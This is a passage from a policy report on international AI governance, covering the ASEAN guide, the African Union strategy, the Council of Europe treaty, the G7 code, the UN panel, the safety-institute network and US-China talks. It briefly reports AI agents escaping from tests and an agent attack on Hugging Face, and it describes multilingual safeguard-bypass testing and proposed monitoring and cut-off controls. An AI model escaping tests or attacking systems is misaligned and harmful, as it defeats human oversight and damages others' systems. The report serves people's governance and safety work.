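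Singapore, the regional guide's main author, has taken the opposite course. Homeland Security Newswire's *Who Is Accountable When AI Goes Global?* describes its system as a combination of voluntary frameworks, testing tools and sector-specific rules, without a comprehensive AI law. Singapore and the member with the strictest law therefore disagree about whether AI rules should be binding, but both can comply with the guide because it is voluntary.

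A company that sells the same recruitment tool in Hanoi and Singapore can use the common vocabulary in ASEAN's guide to describe risk, but it needs separate legal advice for Vietnam. If more members pass their own laws, companies in the region could face incompatible duties even though the members share common principles.

### The African Union's strategy

The African Union's Executive Council adopted a continental AI strategy at its meeting in Accra on 18–19 July 2024. The African Union's *Draft Continental Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2024) dates from May, and ministers for communications endorsed the text in June, according to We Are Tech Africa's *AU to Evaluate AI Strategy and Digital Compact in Accra* (2024). Consultations with stakeholders preceded these steps, according to Akana and King'ori's *The African Union's Continental AI Strategy*.

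The AU Commission coordinated the drafting with its own agencies, regional economic communities, a working group of government experts and independent researchers. No member state that had moved early on AI supplied the text, although Mauritius had published a national AI strategy in 2018. UNESCO, the UN agency for education, science and culture, gave technical support and, according to the May draft, financial support. UNESCO was an outsider, but it was already familiar to African governments, which had helped to adopt its recommendation on AI ethics in 2021.

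The African Union's *Continental Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2024) is mainly a development plan. Its fifteen action areas include farming, health, schools, start-ups, local datasets and computing power. The AU cannot impose the plan, and the strategy gives member states the "ultimate and critical responsibility" for carrying it out.

On safety, the strategy proposes an annual conference, a centre of excellence to analyse risks and an expert group on AI's effects on peace and security. It divides the threats from generative AI into digital, political and physical ones, a list taken from a British government paper on frontier AI. It also calls for the AU Commission to lead Africa's part in debates on existential risks. These proposals set no rules for frontier models, and the strategy does not specify which models governments should worry about or what their developers should have to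 do.

The strategy's eleventh action area calls for the "adoption and implementation" of technical standards to make AI systems safe and secure, which assumes that those standards already exist. The strategy's acknowledgements name the African Telecommunications Union but not ARSO, the African standards organisation, although experts from national standards bodies may have contributed through their governments.

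### Money, uptake and a seat at the table

The strategy aims for AI in Africa to depend mainly on African investment, but it describes financing from the continent's private sector as insignificant. It proposes a regional fund and two forums on financing by 2030, but its section on resources gives no sum. A summit in Kigali in April 2025 proposed a $60 billion Africa AI Fund, to be raised from public, private and charitable sources.

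The AU's timetable is slow. It planned to spend 2025 and 2026 on governance frameworks, national strategies and fundraising, review its AI strategy in 2027, and begin the core projects in 2028, more than three years after adopting the strategy.

When the AU adopted the strategy, six of its members already had national AI strategies: Algeria, Benin, Egypt, Mauritius, Rwanda and Senegal. Ten others had taken significant steps, and one of them, Kenya, published its strategy in March 2025. The timing of a national strategy is weak evidence that the AU's strategy led to it, because many governments outside Africa were writing AI strategies in the same period. Shared definitions, or a national budget for the AU's projects, would be stronger evidence.

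The strategy acknowledges that Africa has little say in global forums. Most meetings take place in rich countries that are expensive to travel to, and news of them often does not reach the people concerned. Some discussions are too technical for the delegates who attend, and many African experts who could follow them have moved abroad. These obstacles are consistent with the under-representation that Roberts and Ziosi found in the ISO and IEC committee on AI.

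ISO's formal rules would allow African countries more influence than they have. When 40 countries take part, 11 votes can defeat an enquiry draft, and 11 countries are only a fifth of the AU's membership. But those countries would first have to join the committee and follow its work for years, and their votes could only block a text. To write one, African standards bodies would need experts who can attend every meeting, and the strategy's training plans mention diplomats and ministry officials more than engineers.

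### A treaty that others could join

The Council of Europe chose binding law and involved the widest range of negotiators. Its ministers adopted the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence on 17 May 2024. The Council's 46 members include all 27 EU states, the United Kingdom, Turkey and Ukraine. TRT World's *Council of Europe adopts first global treaty on Artificial Intelligence* describes two years of work on the treaty with the EU and 11 non-members, including the United States and the Vatican.

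The convention requires governments to keep the use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. They must provide remedies for people whose rights an AI system violates and ensure that the risks and impact of such systems are assessed. They must also consider whether to ban or suspend certain uses. A conference of the parties will review how governments carry this out but will have no power to fine them or companies.

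The Council's then Secretary General, Marija Pejčinović Burić, was only partly right when she credited the result to an "open and inclusive approach" (quoted in Irish Tech News). Civil society groups could comment as observers, but from early 2023 governments negotiated the wording in a drafting group without them. The United States had asked for this because it did not want its negotiating positions to become public.

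### The dispute over private companies

The hardest question was whether the convention should cover companies that use AI for their own purposes. The United States, supported by the United Kingdom, Canada and others, wanted the duties to apply to public authorities and to let each government decide whether to extend them to the private sector. The European Commission and civil society groups objected that companies build most AI systems and that a treaty excluding them would leave much of the harm unaddressed.

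Article 3 contains the compromise. The convention applies fully to public authorities and to companies that act on their behalf. For all other private activity, governments must address the risks "in a manner conforming with the object and purpose" of the convention, and declare how they will do so. They can apply the convention's principles and obligations to companies, or take "other appropriate measures".

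The Dutch Treaty Database's *Kaderverdrag van de Raad van Europa over artificiële intelligentie* includes two declarations that differ on how the convention will cover the private sector. The EU will apply the convention's duties to companies through the AI Act. Ukraine will instead take other appropriate measures, which it does not specify. A bank that uses an AI system to refuse loans in the EU has duties under the AI Act that also fulfil the convention. In a country that takes Ukraine's approach, the bank's duties depend on which measures the government considers appropriate.

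The compromise's flexible wording kept the United States in the negotiations, and the country signed the convention in September 2024. This was potentially valuable for frontier AI because most leading developers are American. But the same flexibility means that US ratification would not necessarily change what those developers do.

The convention has no separate rules for frontier models. Its research exemption covers the development of systems that are not yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. A government could argue that, under this exception, the convention applies to a test in which agents can reach other people's systems. Nobody can use this argument yet, because the convention is not in force. The AI Act's research exclusion, which lawyers argued over after the Hugging Face attack, has no exception worded this way.

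### One ratification out of five

The convention enters into force just over three months after five signatories have ratified it, including at least three Council of Europe members, according to BABL AI's *Council of Europe Opens Historic AI and Human Rights Treaty for Signatures*. It had 21 signatories when Albania signed on 15 June 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026).

The EU ratified the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence on 15 May 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026). The European Parliament had earlier approved EU signature by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions, according to *Parliament approves EU signature of Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (European Interest, 2026). On 1 September, the Dutch Treaty Database still listed no other ratifications. Because of the convention's waiting period, ratifications after that date cannot bring it into force before 1 January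 2027.

The EU counts towards the five ratifications the treaty needs, but not towards the three that must come from Council of Europe members, because it is not a member. It joined in place of its 27 states, so those three will probably have to come from the 19 members outside the EU. Switzerland is one candidate, but in early 2025 its government did not plan to put the necessary legal changes out for consultation until the end of 2026.

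The convention is less closely tied to the EU's AI Act than Commission President Ursula von der Leyen suggested. When it opened for signature, she wrote that the Act "goes global", as Eunews reported. The EU can meet its obligations under the convention through the Act, but the other signatories can meet theirs without copying it. The convention's definition of an AI system comes from the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, rather than the EU. Although the convention was designed to be binding, it bound no one more than two years after adoption. By then, Singapore's voluntary headings already appeared in a second ASEAN text.

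### Holding members together, or taking rules from others

The US-ASEAN Business Council's *ASEAN Releases Regional Guide on AI Governance and Ethics* argues that soft rules allow for the large differences in digital readiness and institutional capacity among ASEAN countries. The council lobbies for American companies and contributed to the guide, but its point is sound, because a law that requires expert inspectors would achieve little in a country that has none. LSE's *Southeast Asia Artificial Intelligence Governance Guide in Formation* (2024) adds that ASEAN avoided siding with any of the global powers. Some members have since used that freedom to join China's World AI Cooperation Organization.

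Non-binding texts are also easier to revise. ASEAN added generative AI to its guidance within a year, whereas the EU needed a new regulation to change its deadlines. Vietnam's neighbours can see whether the binding duties in its law work before they decide on their own.

Critics counter that a region without binding rules of its own ends up following other people's. *Beyond the Matrix*, from the American think tank CSIS, identifies an urgent need for more comprehensive governance in Southeast Asia, where Google, Microsoft, Huawei and Alibaba are all investing in data centres or cloud services. The 2025 extension gives critics some support, because it repeatedly recommends that ASEAN align its future guidelines with ISO, NIST and the OECD, and most ASEAN governments have little influence in NIST or the OECD.

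Yeong Zee Kin, who heads the Singapore Academy of Law, told Gordon (2024) that principles for responsible AI are fairly consistent around the world, which makes it easier for Southeast Asian governments to use other rules as templates. This is a good argument for borrowing principles such as transparency, but a weaker one for borrowing rules on frontier models, because a template from California or Brussels leaves the developer to decide how much risk to accept.

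Binding regional rules would not necessarily solve this. ASEAN has almost 700 million people, more than the EU, but a developer deals with separate national markets and could lose little by delaying its product in one of them. The members would need a shared regulator, or at least a shared law, before they could make the kind of demands the EU makes. That is unlikely soon, because it would require consensus among governments as different as Singapore's and Vietnam's.

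Regional bodies have a better chance of writing the rules where they know something developers do not. A model may refuse a dangerous request in English but answer it in Khmer or Hausa, and developers have less reason to test languages with few paying customers. ASEAN's extension proposes common benchmarks for the region's languages and cultures, and Singapore, Thailand and Vietnam already have language models and datasets that could help build them. The AU's strategy also calls for African datasets. A good test in these languages would cost far less than a frontier model, and developers in any country could adopt it without waiting for a treaty.

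## Governments together: the G7, the United Nations and the AI safety institutes

A safety test in Khmer or Hausa needs people who speak the language and people who know how to test a model, and few governments have both. Some governments have pooled their expertise through a network of AI safety institutes, government bodies that test advanced models and develop testing methods. Governments also negotiate over AI in the G7, a group of seven rich democracies, and at the United Nations, where every state has a seat, but none of the three can give orders to developers.

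| | G7 | United Nations | Institute network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members | Seven governments and the EU | 193 states | Ten at the launch |
| Who drafts | Officials, led by the year's host country | Diplomats, led by two chosen states | Technical staff |
| How they decide | Everyone agrees | Consensus if possible, otherwise a vote | Those who take part agree |
| First result | Code of conduct, October 2023 | First session of the AI dialogue, July 2026 | First joint test, November 2024 |
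| Time from political decision | 5 months | 21 months | 6 months |

### The Hiroshima code and the OECD's questionnaire

G7 leaders began their work on AI at Hiroshima in May 2023, six months after the release of ChatGPT. On 30 October they published a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI. Its eleven actions include testing models before release, looking for vulnerabilities afterwards, publishing what the models can and cannot do, and sharing information about incidents. The tenth is to help write international technical standards and adopt them where appropriate.

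Five months is fast for seven governments and the EU. It helped that they could borrow from the eight voluntary commitments that seven American companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, had made at the White House in July 2023. Each commitment has a counterpart in the G7 code, which adds actions on companies' governance policies, technical standards, and personal data and intellectual property. The companies and the White House had therefore settled much of the content before the G7 finished its text.

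The code gave outsiders no way to tell whether a company followed it. The G7 asked the OECD to design a reporting framework, which opened in February 2025, 15 months after the code. Any organisation that develops advanced AI can fill in its questionnaire on risk evaluation, risk management, security, transparency, governance, incidents, the marking of AI-generated content, safety research, and the use of AI for wider human interests. The first 20 organisations to report included Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and several Japanese technology companies.

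The OECD publishes companies' answers but does not audit or grade them. If a company writes that outside experts test its models, it has answered the question, whether it hired two experts for an afternoon or thirty for a month. Publication still has some use, because a journalist or a rival can compare the answer with what the company does. But a company that gives a vague answer, or none, faces no penalty.

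The framework changed in May 2026, around the time of a meeting of the G7's digital ministers. According to Tanner and colleagues, the new version draws on more data sources, and its backers are also encouraging wider use of the OECD's existing classification of AI incidents. If some of that data comes from outside the companies, readers could begin to check the companies' answers. G7 leaders gave the update little support, and their texts from the summit a month later did not mention the Hiroshima process.

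### Executives at the leaders' table

That summit took place in Évian-les-Bains from 15 to 17 June. France, the host, invited executives from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Mistral AI and Salesforce. They discussed regulation, networks and AI infrastructure with the leaders over a working lunch. Tanner and colleagues call the invitation unprecedented.

The leaders adopted nine declarations. Their AI commitments were mainly about protecting children, for example through chatbots that adapt their language to a child's age and joint measures against AI-generated sexual abuse material. They also discussed supply chains and sharing information about incidents. Child protection is easier to agree on than frontier risk, because every G7 government faces the same harm at home and none has to slow down a leading developer to address it.

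On 1 July Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the US Federal Communications Commission, argued in an article for Brookings that the G7 should accept an offer of AI standards but make the standards enforceable. Enforcement is the difficult part because the G7 has no inspectors, court or power to impose fines. Its members would have to give the standards force through their own laws or contracts.

Some G7 governments could enforce a shared standard without much new legislation. In California, a company's promise to the G7 would become enforceable once the company repeated it in its published framework. The European Commission could treat an agreed test as part of the "state of the art" that signatories of its code of practice have promised to meet. Japan, which relies mostly on voluntary guidance for AI, would have to do more. At first, probably only two or three authorities would enforce a G7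 standard.

It also matters who writes the standards. In September Aidan Gomez, the head of the Canadian developer Cohere, criticised a request by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that Washington loosen antitrust rules so that companies could cooperate on safety. CityNews' *As the debate over AI's safety rages on around the world* (2026) quotes Gomez as objecting to "a few companies in Silicon Valley setting the bar". Cohere competes with those companies, so he isn't neutral. But the largest developers would be tempted to propose tests that their own models already pass and that a smaller rival could not afford to run. If governments adopted the companies' text unchanged, enforcing it would make that problem worse.

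### A forum for 193 states

The UN took longer to produce anything, because its members first had to agree on what kind of body they wanted. CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals* traces the UN's plan to an advisory body, which recommended a scientific panel and a regular policy dialogue in September 2024. Member states promised both that month in the Global Digital Compact. Spain and Costa Rica led the negotiations on the details, and in August 2025 the General Assembly approved by consensus a final version that left out military uses of AI.

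The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members from all five UN regions and a three-year mandate. Its co-chairs are Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian AI pioneer, and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist. In its preliminary report from July 2026, the panel found that reliable methods of controlling AI agents lag behind the agents' growing abilities. It also described a version of Collingridge's dilemma, in which it may be too late to act by the time the evidence is clear.

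The co-chairs declined to recommend policies, saying this would politicise the evidence. That is a sensible way to keep 193 governments reading it, but it leaves the hard step of turning evidence into policy for the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July.

In the six months of consultations before the meeting, which drew more than 1,500 written submissions, governments put capacity-building first and most other groups put safety first. The two aims can support each other, since a country needs trained staff before it can test a model, but they compete for time and money. A ministry in a country without a frontier developer can use computing power and training straight away, whereas it could not enforce a safety rule for developers abroad and would find the rule's benefits harder to see. The submissions came from people who chose to write to the UN about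 AI governance, so the other groups' ranking may overstate how much the wider public worries about safety.

Every state has an equal voice in the dialogue, so it will probably focus on what most of them want, which is access to the technology. The UN's telecommunications agency has also focused on access through its AI for Good Global Commission, a body of about 44 heads of state, UN officials and executives. At its first meeting in July, the commission gave priority to the 2.2 billion people who are still offline.

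The United States, home to most of the leading developers, has opposed central rule-making from the start. The day before the UN launched the dialogue in September 2025, Michael Kratsios, the White House's science adviser, told the Security Council that the United States rejected "centralized control and global governance" of AI. CSIS explains that the Trump administration would rather set de facto standards by getting other countries to adopt American technology. China wants the UN to be the main forum. Each government thus prefers the route on which it expects to have more influence, the United States through its products and China through the support it can count on from many developing countries that complain of being left out.

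The American boycott was incomplete. Microsoft and Meta spoke at the launch, and in Geneva a White House adviser, Katie Strickland, gave a speech on adoption and economic growth. But she attended at working level, which committed Washington to nothing. The General Assembly has so far authorised only one more session, in New York in May 2027. Tanner and colleagues summarise a Brookings dialogue in which some participants saw Geneva as the first real chance for poorer countries to influence global AI governance, while others found the discussion abstract.

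### From safety summits to measurement

The safety institutes came out of a separate series of summits. In November 2023, at Bletchley Park in England, 28 countries and the EU, including the United States, China and India, acknowledged that frontier AI could cause catastrophic harm. At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, companies promised to publish safety frameworks and governments agreed to link their institutes. The series then moved away from safety. Paris hosted an "AI Action Summit" in February 2025, and India hosted an "AI Impact Summit" a year later. The United States and the United Kingdom refused to sign the Paris declaration.

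The institutes' network held its first meeting in San Francisco in November 2024. Its founding members were Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. China was not among them. For the launch, the American, British and Singaporean institutes had tested the same model, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, and found that seemingly minor differences in method could change the scores. This matters for any law that sets a numerical threshold, because a model might pass in one country and fail in another despite being equally dangerous in both.

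Singapore led a larger exercise in 2025. Nine of the ten founding members, all except the United States, tested two open-weight models in ten languages, including English, Farsi, Kiswahili, Malay and Telugu. They translated more than 6,000 prompts on five subjects: privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property, and attempts to bypass a model's safeguards. Another AI model classified each answer as acceptable or not, and human reviewers who knew the language checked the classifications.

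The models' safeguards and the reliability of the automated judge both varied with the language and the kind of harm. The judge's reliability matters more for later tests. If a judge is less accurate in Telugu than in English, a tester may report a difference between languages that comes partly from the judge. The institutes concluded that testers need translations that fit the local culture, better instructions for automated judges and clearer guidelines for human reviewers, but they did not set a pass mark. With only two models, the exercise was better suited to improving the method than to ranking developers.

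Such a method does not automatically become a standard. The institutes are not members of SC 42, the ISO and IEC committee on AI, so a national standards body would have to send their staff as experts or propose their text as a new project. Roberts and Ziosi found these links weak. NIST is in a better position than most because it houses the American institute and writes preliminary drafts for standards bodies, but it did not take part in the language exercise.

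The EU's code of practice offers a quicker route. The AI Office represents the EU in the network, and officials who helped develop a testing method there can ask a company that signed the code why it used a worse one, without needing an ISO vote. A joint test could then affect what frontier developers do years before it appears in a formal standard, at least for dangers that the institutes know how to measure.

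The network has dropped "safety" from its name. Britain renamed its institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, the American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June, and in December the network became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator. The new name accurately describes the joint tests, and it made it easier for the US administration, which distrusts talk of AI safety, to remain a member. The change may also narrow the network's purpose, since agreeing on how to measure a capability does not oblige anyone to act on the result.

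### Eleven norms for cyberspace, and then two tracks

Governments went through a similar process over how states should behave in cyberspace. In 2004 the UN convened a group of experts from 15 governments, which could not agree on a report. In 2013 a later group agreed that international law applies to what states do online, and in 2015 another agreed on 11 voluntary norms. States should not, for example, knowingly damage another country's critical infrastructure or attack the emergency teams that respond to computer incidents. The General Assembly endorsed the norms by consensus, 11 years after the first group began.

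The next group failed in 2017, mainly because its members disagreed over how international law applies to self-defence and countermeasures. In 2018 Russia proposed a new group open to every state, while the United States proposed another small group of experts. The General Assembly approved both, since many countries voted for each. For two years, the UN's work on the subject was split between two sets of talks with different members and sponsors.

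The split changed the text surprisingly little. In 2021 the two groups reported two months apart, and both reaffirmed the eleven norms. Neither Russia nor the United States wanted to reopen a list that had taken so long to negotiate. The first usable text had become the reference, even for governments that disagreed on almost every related issue. In 2025 states agreed to replace the temporary groups with one permanent mechanism.

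Accepting the norms did not guarantee compliance. In June 2017, two years after Russia accepted them, malware called NotPetya spread from Ukraine and disabled shipping companies and factories around the world. The American and British governments blamed the Russian military. Russia denied responsibility, and the UN had no body with the authority to decide who was right. The accusers could at least use the agreed language of the norms to describe what was wrong with the attack.

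Some of this applies directly to AI, because a state that uses an AI agent to shut down a foreign power station violates the same norm as one that uses human hackers. The comparison is weaker for rules on developing models. The cyber norms concern what governments do, so a government that accepts them can order its armed forces to follow them. To carry out a promise about frontier models, it has to control private companies, which usually requires a law. But there are far fewer frontier developers than hackers, and most are in two countries, so an agreement would require monitoring fewer organisations.

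### A call without the leading AI powers

The summer's incidents brought the subject back to the UN in September 2026. On the 21st, as leaders gathered for the General Assembly, Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched a joint call for control of frontier models. The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control* lists the EU and 20 countries among the signatories, including Canada, Germany, Kenya, Singapore, South Africa and Turkey.

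Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) summarises a call for mandatory safety testing, shared reporting of incidents and possibly a new UN-backed institution. The institution would set standards, enable verification and bring states together when a model crosses a capability threshold. The call is not binding, and it asks UN members only to explore the idea of the institution.

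The United States, China, India, the United Kingdom, France and Japan did not sign the call, according to the Singapore newspaper Zaobao's *20多国发联合声明 吁对前沿AI设具约束力安全措施*, which adds that it remained open for more signatures. At least four of the seven G7 governments were therefore missing, including France, which had just hosted the summit in Évian. Their absence limits what the signatories can do by themselves. An institution would have to learn that a model had crossed a threshold before it could call a meeting, and most of the companies that could tell it are in countries that did not sign. The EU is the signatory best placed to help, because the AI Act already gives its officials a right to information about models on the European market.

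President Trump told the General Assembly the next day that the United States rejected any attempt to "construct a globalist scheme" to control AI, according to Karadeglija (2026), in *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI*. At a Security Council meeting on 23 September, however, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asked for common standards for measuring capabilities and assessing risks, and for systems to report incidents quickly and accurately. Amodei proposed starting with narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. He also wanted systems that let states assess frontier models, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026).

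Bengio asked the Council for a common definition of an AI incident, a shared way to report one, and agreements to promote AI that is safe by design. He has an interest in the third, since Canada and Germany had just announced up to $300 million for such work by him and his non-profit, LawZero. The first two requests are more practical and less open to that objection. A definition would require little of governments, and without one they cannot count how often agents escape from tests.

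The scientific panel had also become bolder since July. On the day of the joint call, it published a report on the attack on Hugging Face. The report warned that traditional ways of assuring safety were failing and recommended several layers of protection, as in aviation and nuclear power: limits on the tools that agents can use, records of what they do, monitoring, and a way to cut them off. These are engineering measures, so the panel can say that it still leaves policy to governments, but a regulator could turn most of them into requirements with little rewriting.

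### A channel between Washington and Beijing

Participants in the Brookings dialogue had expected little from the General Assembly unless the United States and China cooperated on specific problems. The two governments did begin to cooperate that month, but outside the UN. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that they began a dialogue during trade negotiations in September, under the mechanism they use for economic disputes. They had held one earlier round of talks on AI, in Geneva in May 2024.

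When Trump and President Xi Jinping met in Washington a few days later, they agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). The White House said a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" would meet by November, according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026).

US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in a November speech that the US and China would use their new AI dialogue to warn each other promptly about serious incidents and try to prevent misunderstandings. According to the Russian state outlet Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), he also expected them to exchange best practices for "evaluating and testing advanced models before their release". Neither the UN nor the G7 could offer an exchange of testing practices on the same scale, because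 no other two countries have as many frontier developers.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. They promised more cooperation on AI but announced no major breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*. Press accounts do not mention officials comparing tests or settling how the incident channel would work. Three days earlier, Washington had tightened its restrictions on chips for Chinese companies. Both leaders evidently wanted to keep the safety talks separate from the chip dispute, which is encouraging, though neither had yet needed to give anything up for the talks.

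The most specific result concerned the armed forces. Bessent said afterwards that the two presidents had agreed to start no major military operation "without a human being involved" (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks included this. In November 2024, by contrast, Xi and President Joe Biden agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments put it in writing. The new promise covers far more operations, but Bessent's account is the only source for its wording, and "involved" could mean anything from planning an attack to launching it.

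The incident channel has a more practical weakness, which is that governments can only warn each other about incidents they know of, and no US federal law requires developers to report them. Beijing might learn of an escaped agent from the press unless the company, or a US state that has received its report, quickly informs Washington. The two governments also need to decide what counts as a serious incident, a question Bengio also put to the Security Council. They may return to it in December, when Trump and Xi are expected to meet at the G20 summit in Miami, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

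### Canada's board and Europe's search for partners

In September, Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, proposed a different institution, a "technology stability board" modelled on the Financial Stability Board, which the G20 created in 2009 after the financial crisis. The Financial Stability Board brings together finance ministries, central banks and regulators to watch for dangers to the financial system and recommend rules. Its recommendations are not legally binding, but members commit to carrying them out and review one another's progress.

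Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, discussed the plan with his G7 counterparts on 22 September. In Narcity's *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization*, he describes a board that would evaluate models before their release to make sure they do what they are supposed to. This goes well beyond the role of the Financial Stability Board, which leaves bank inspections to national supervisors. A technology board on the same lines would leave testing to national institutes and compare their results, and it would depend on countries that have such an institute and access to unreleased models. The United States has both, in CAISI and its agreements with developers.

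The timing also makes the proposal harder to carry out. A G20 decision gave the financial board its authority, but the United States chairs the G20 in 2026 and takes over the G7 presidency in 2027. Canada could start sooner with a smaller group of willing countries, but that would leave out the government with the best access. On 3 December, days after an attack on Canadian government systems, Solomon said the need for a board had become more urgent. When asked whether it would definitely be set up, he said only that Canada was working with its allies, according to Global News' *AI minister says Canada urgently needs global safety board* (2026).

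The EU has looked for partners in the same places. Commission President Ursula von der Leyen signed the September call and said Europe would work with Canada and other countries on model evaluations, early warnings and AI security. This cooperation is much less than a global pact, and it commits no government that has a leading developer. It is also close to what the institutes' network already does. The EU and Canada belong to the network, as do Singapore, Australia and Kenya, which also signed the call. These governments could start with common evaluations and warnings there, without waiting for a new institution or Washington's consent. They would still need developers' permission to test a model before its release, except where a law such as the AI Act lets them insist.
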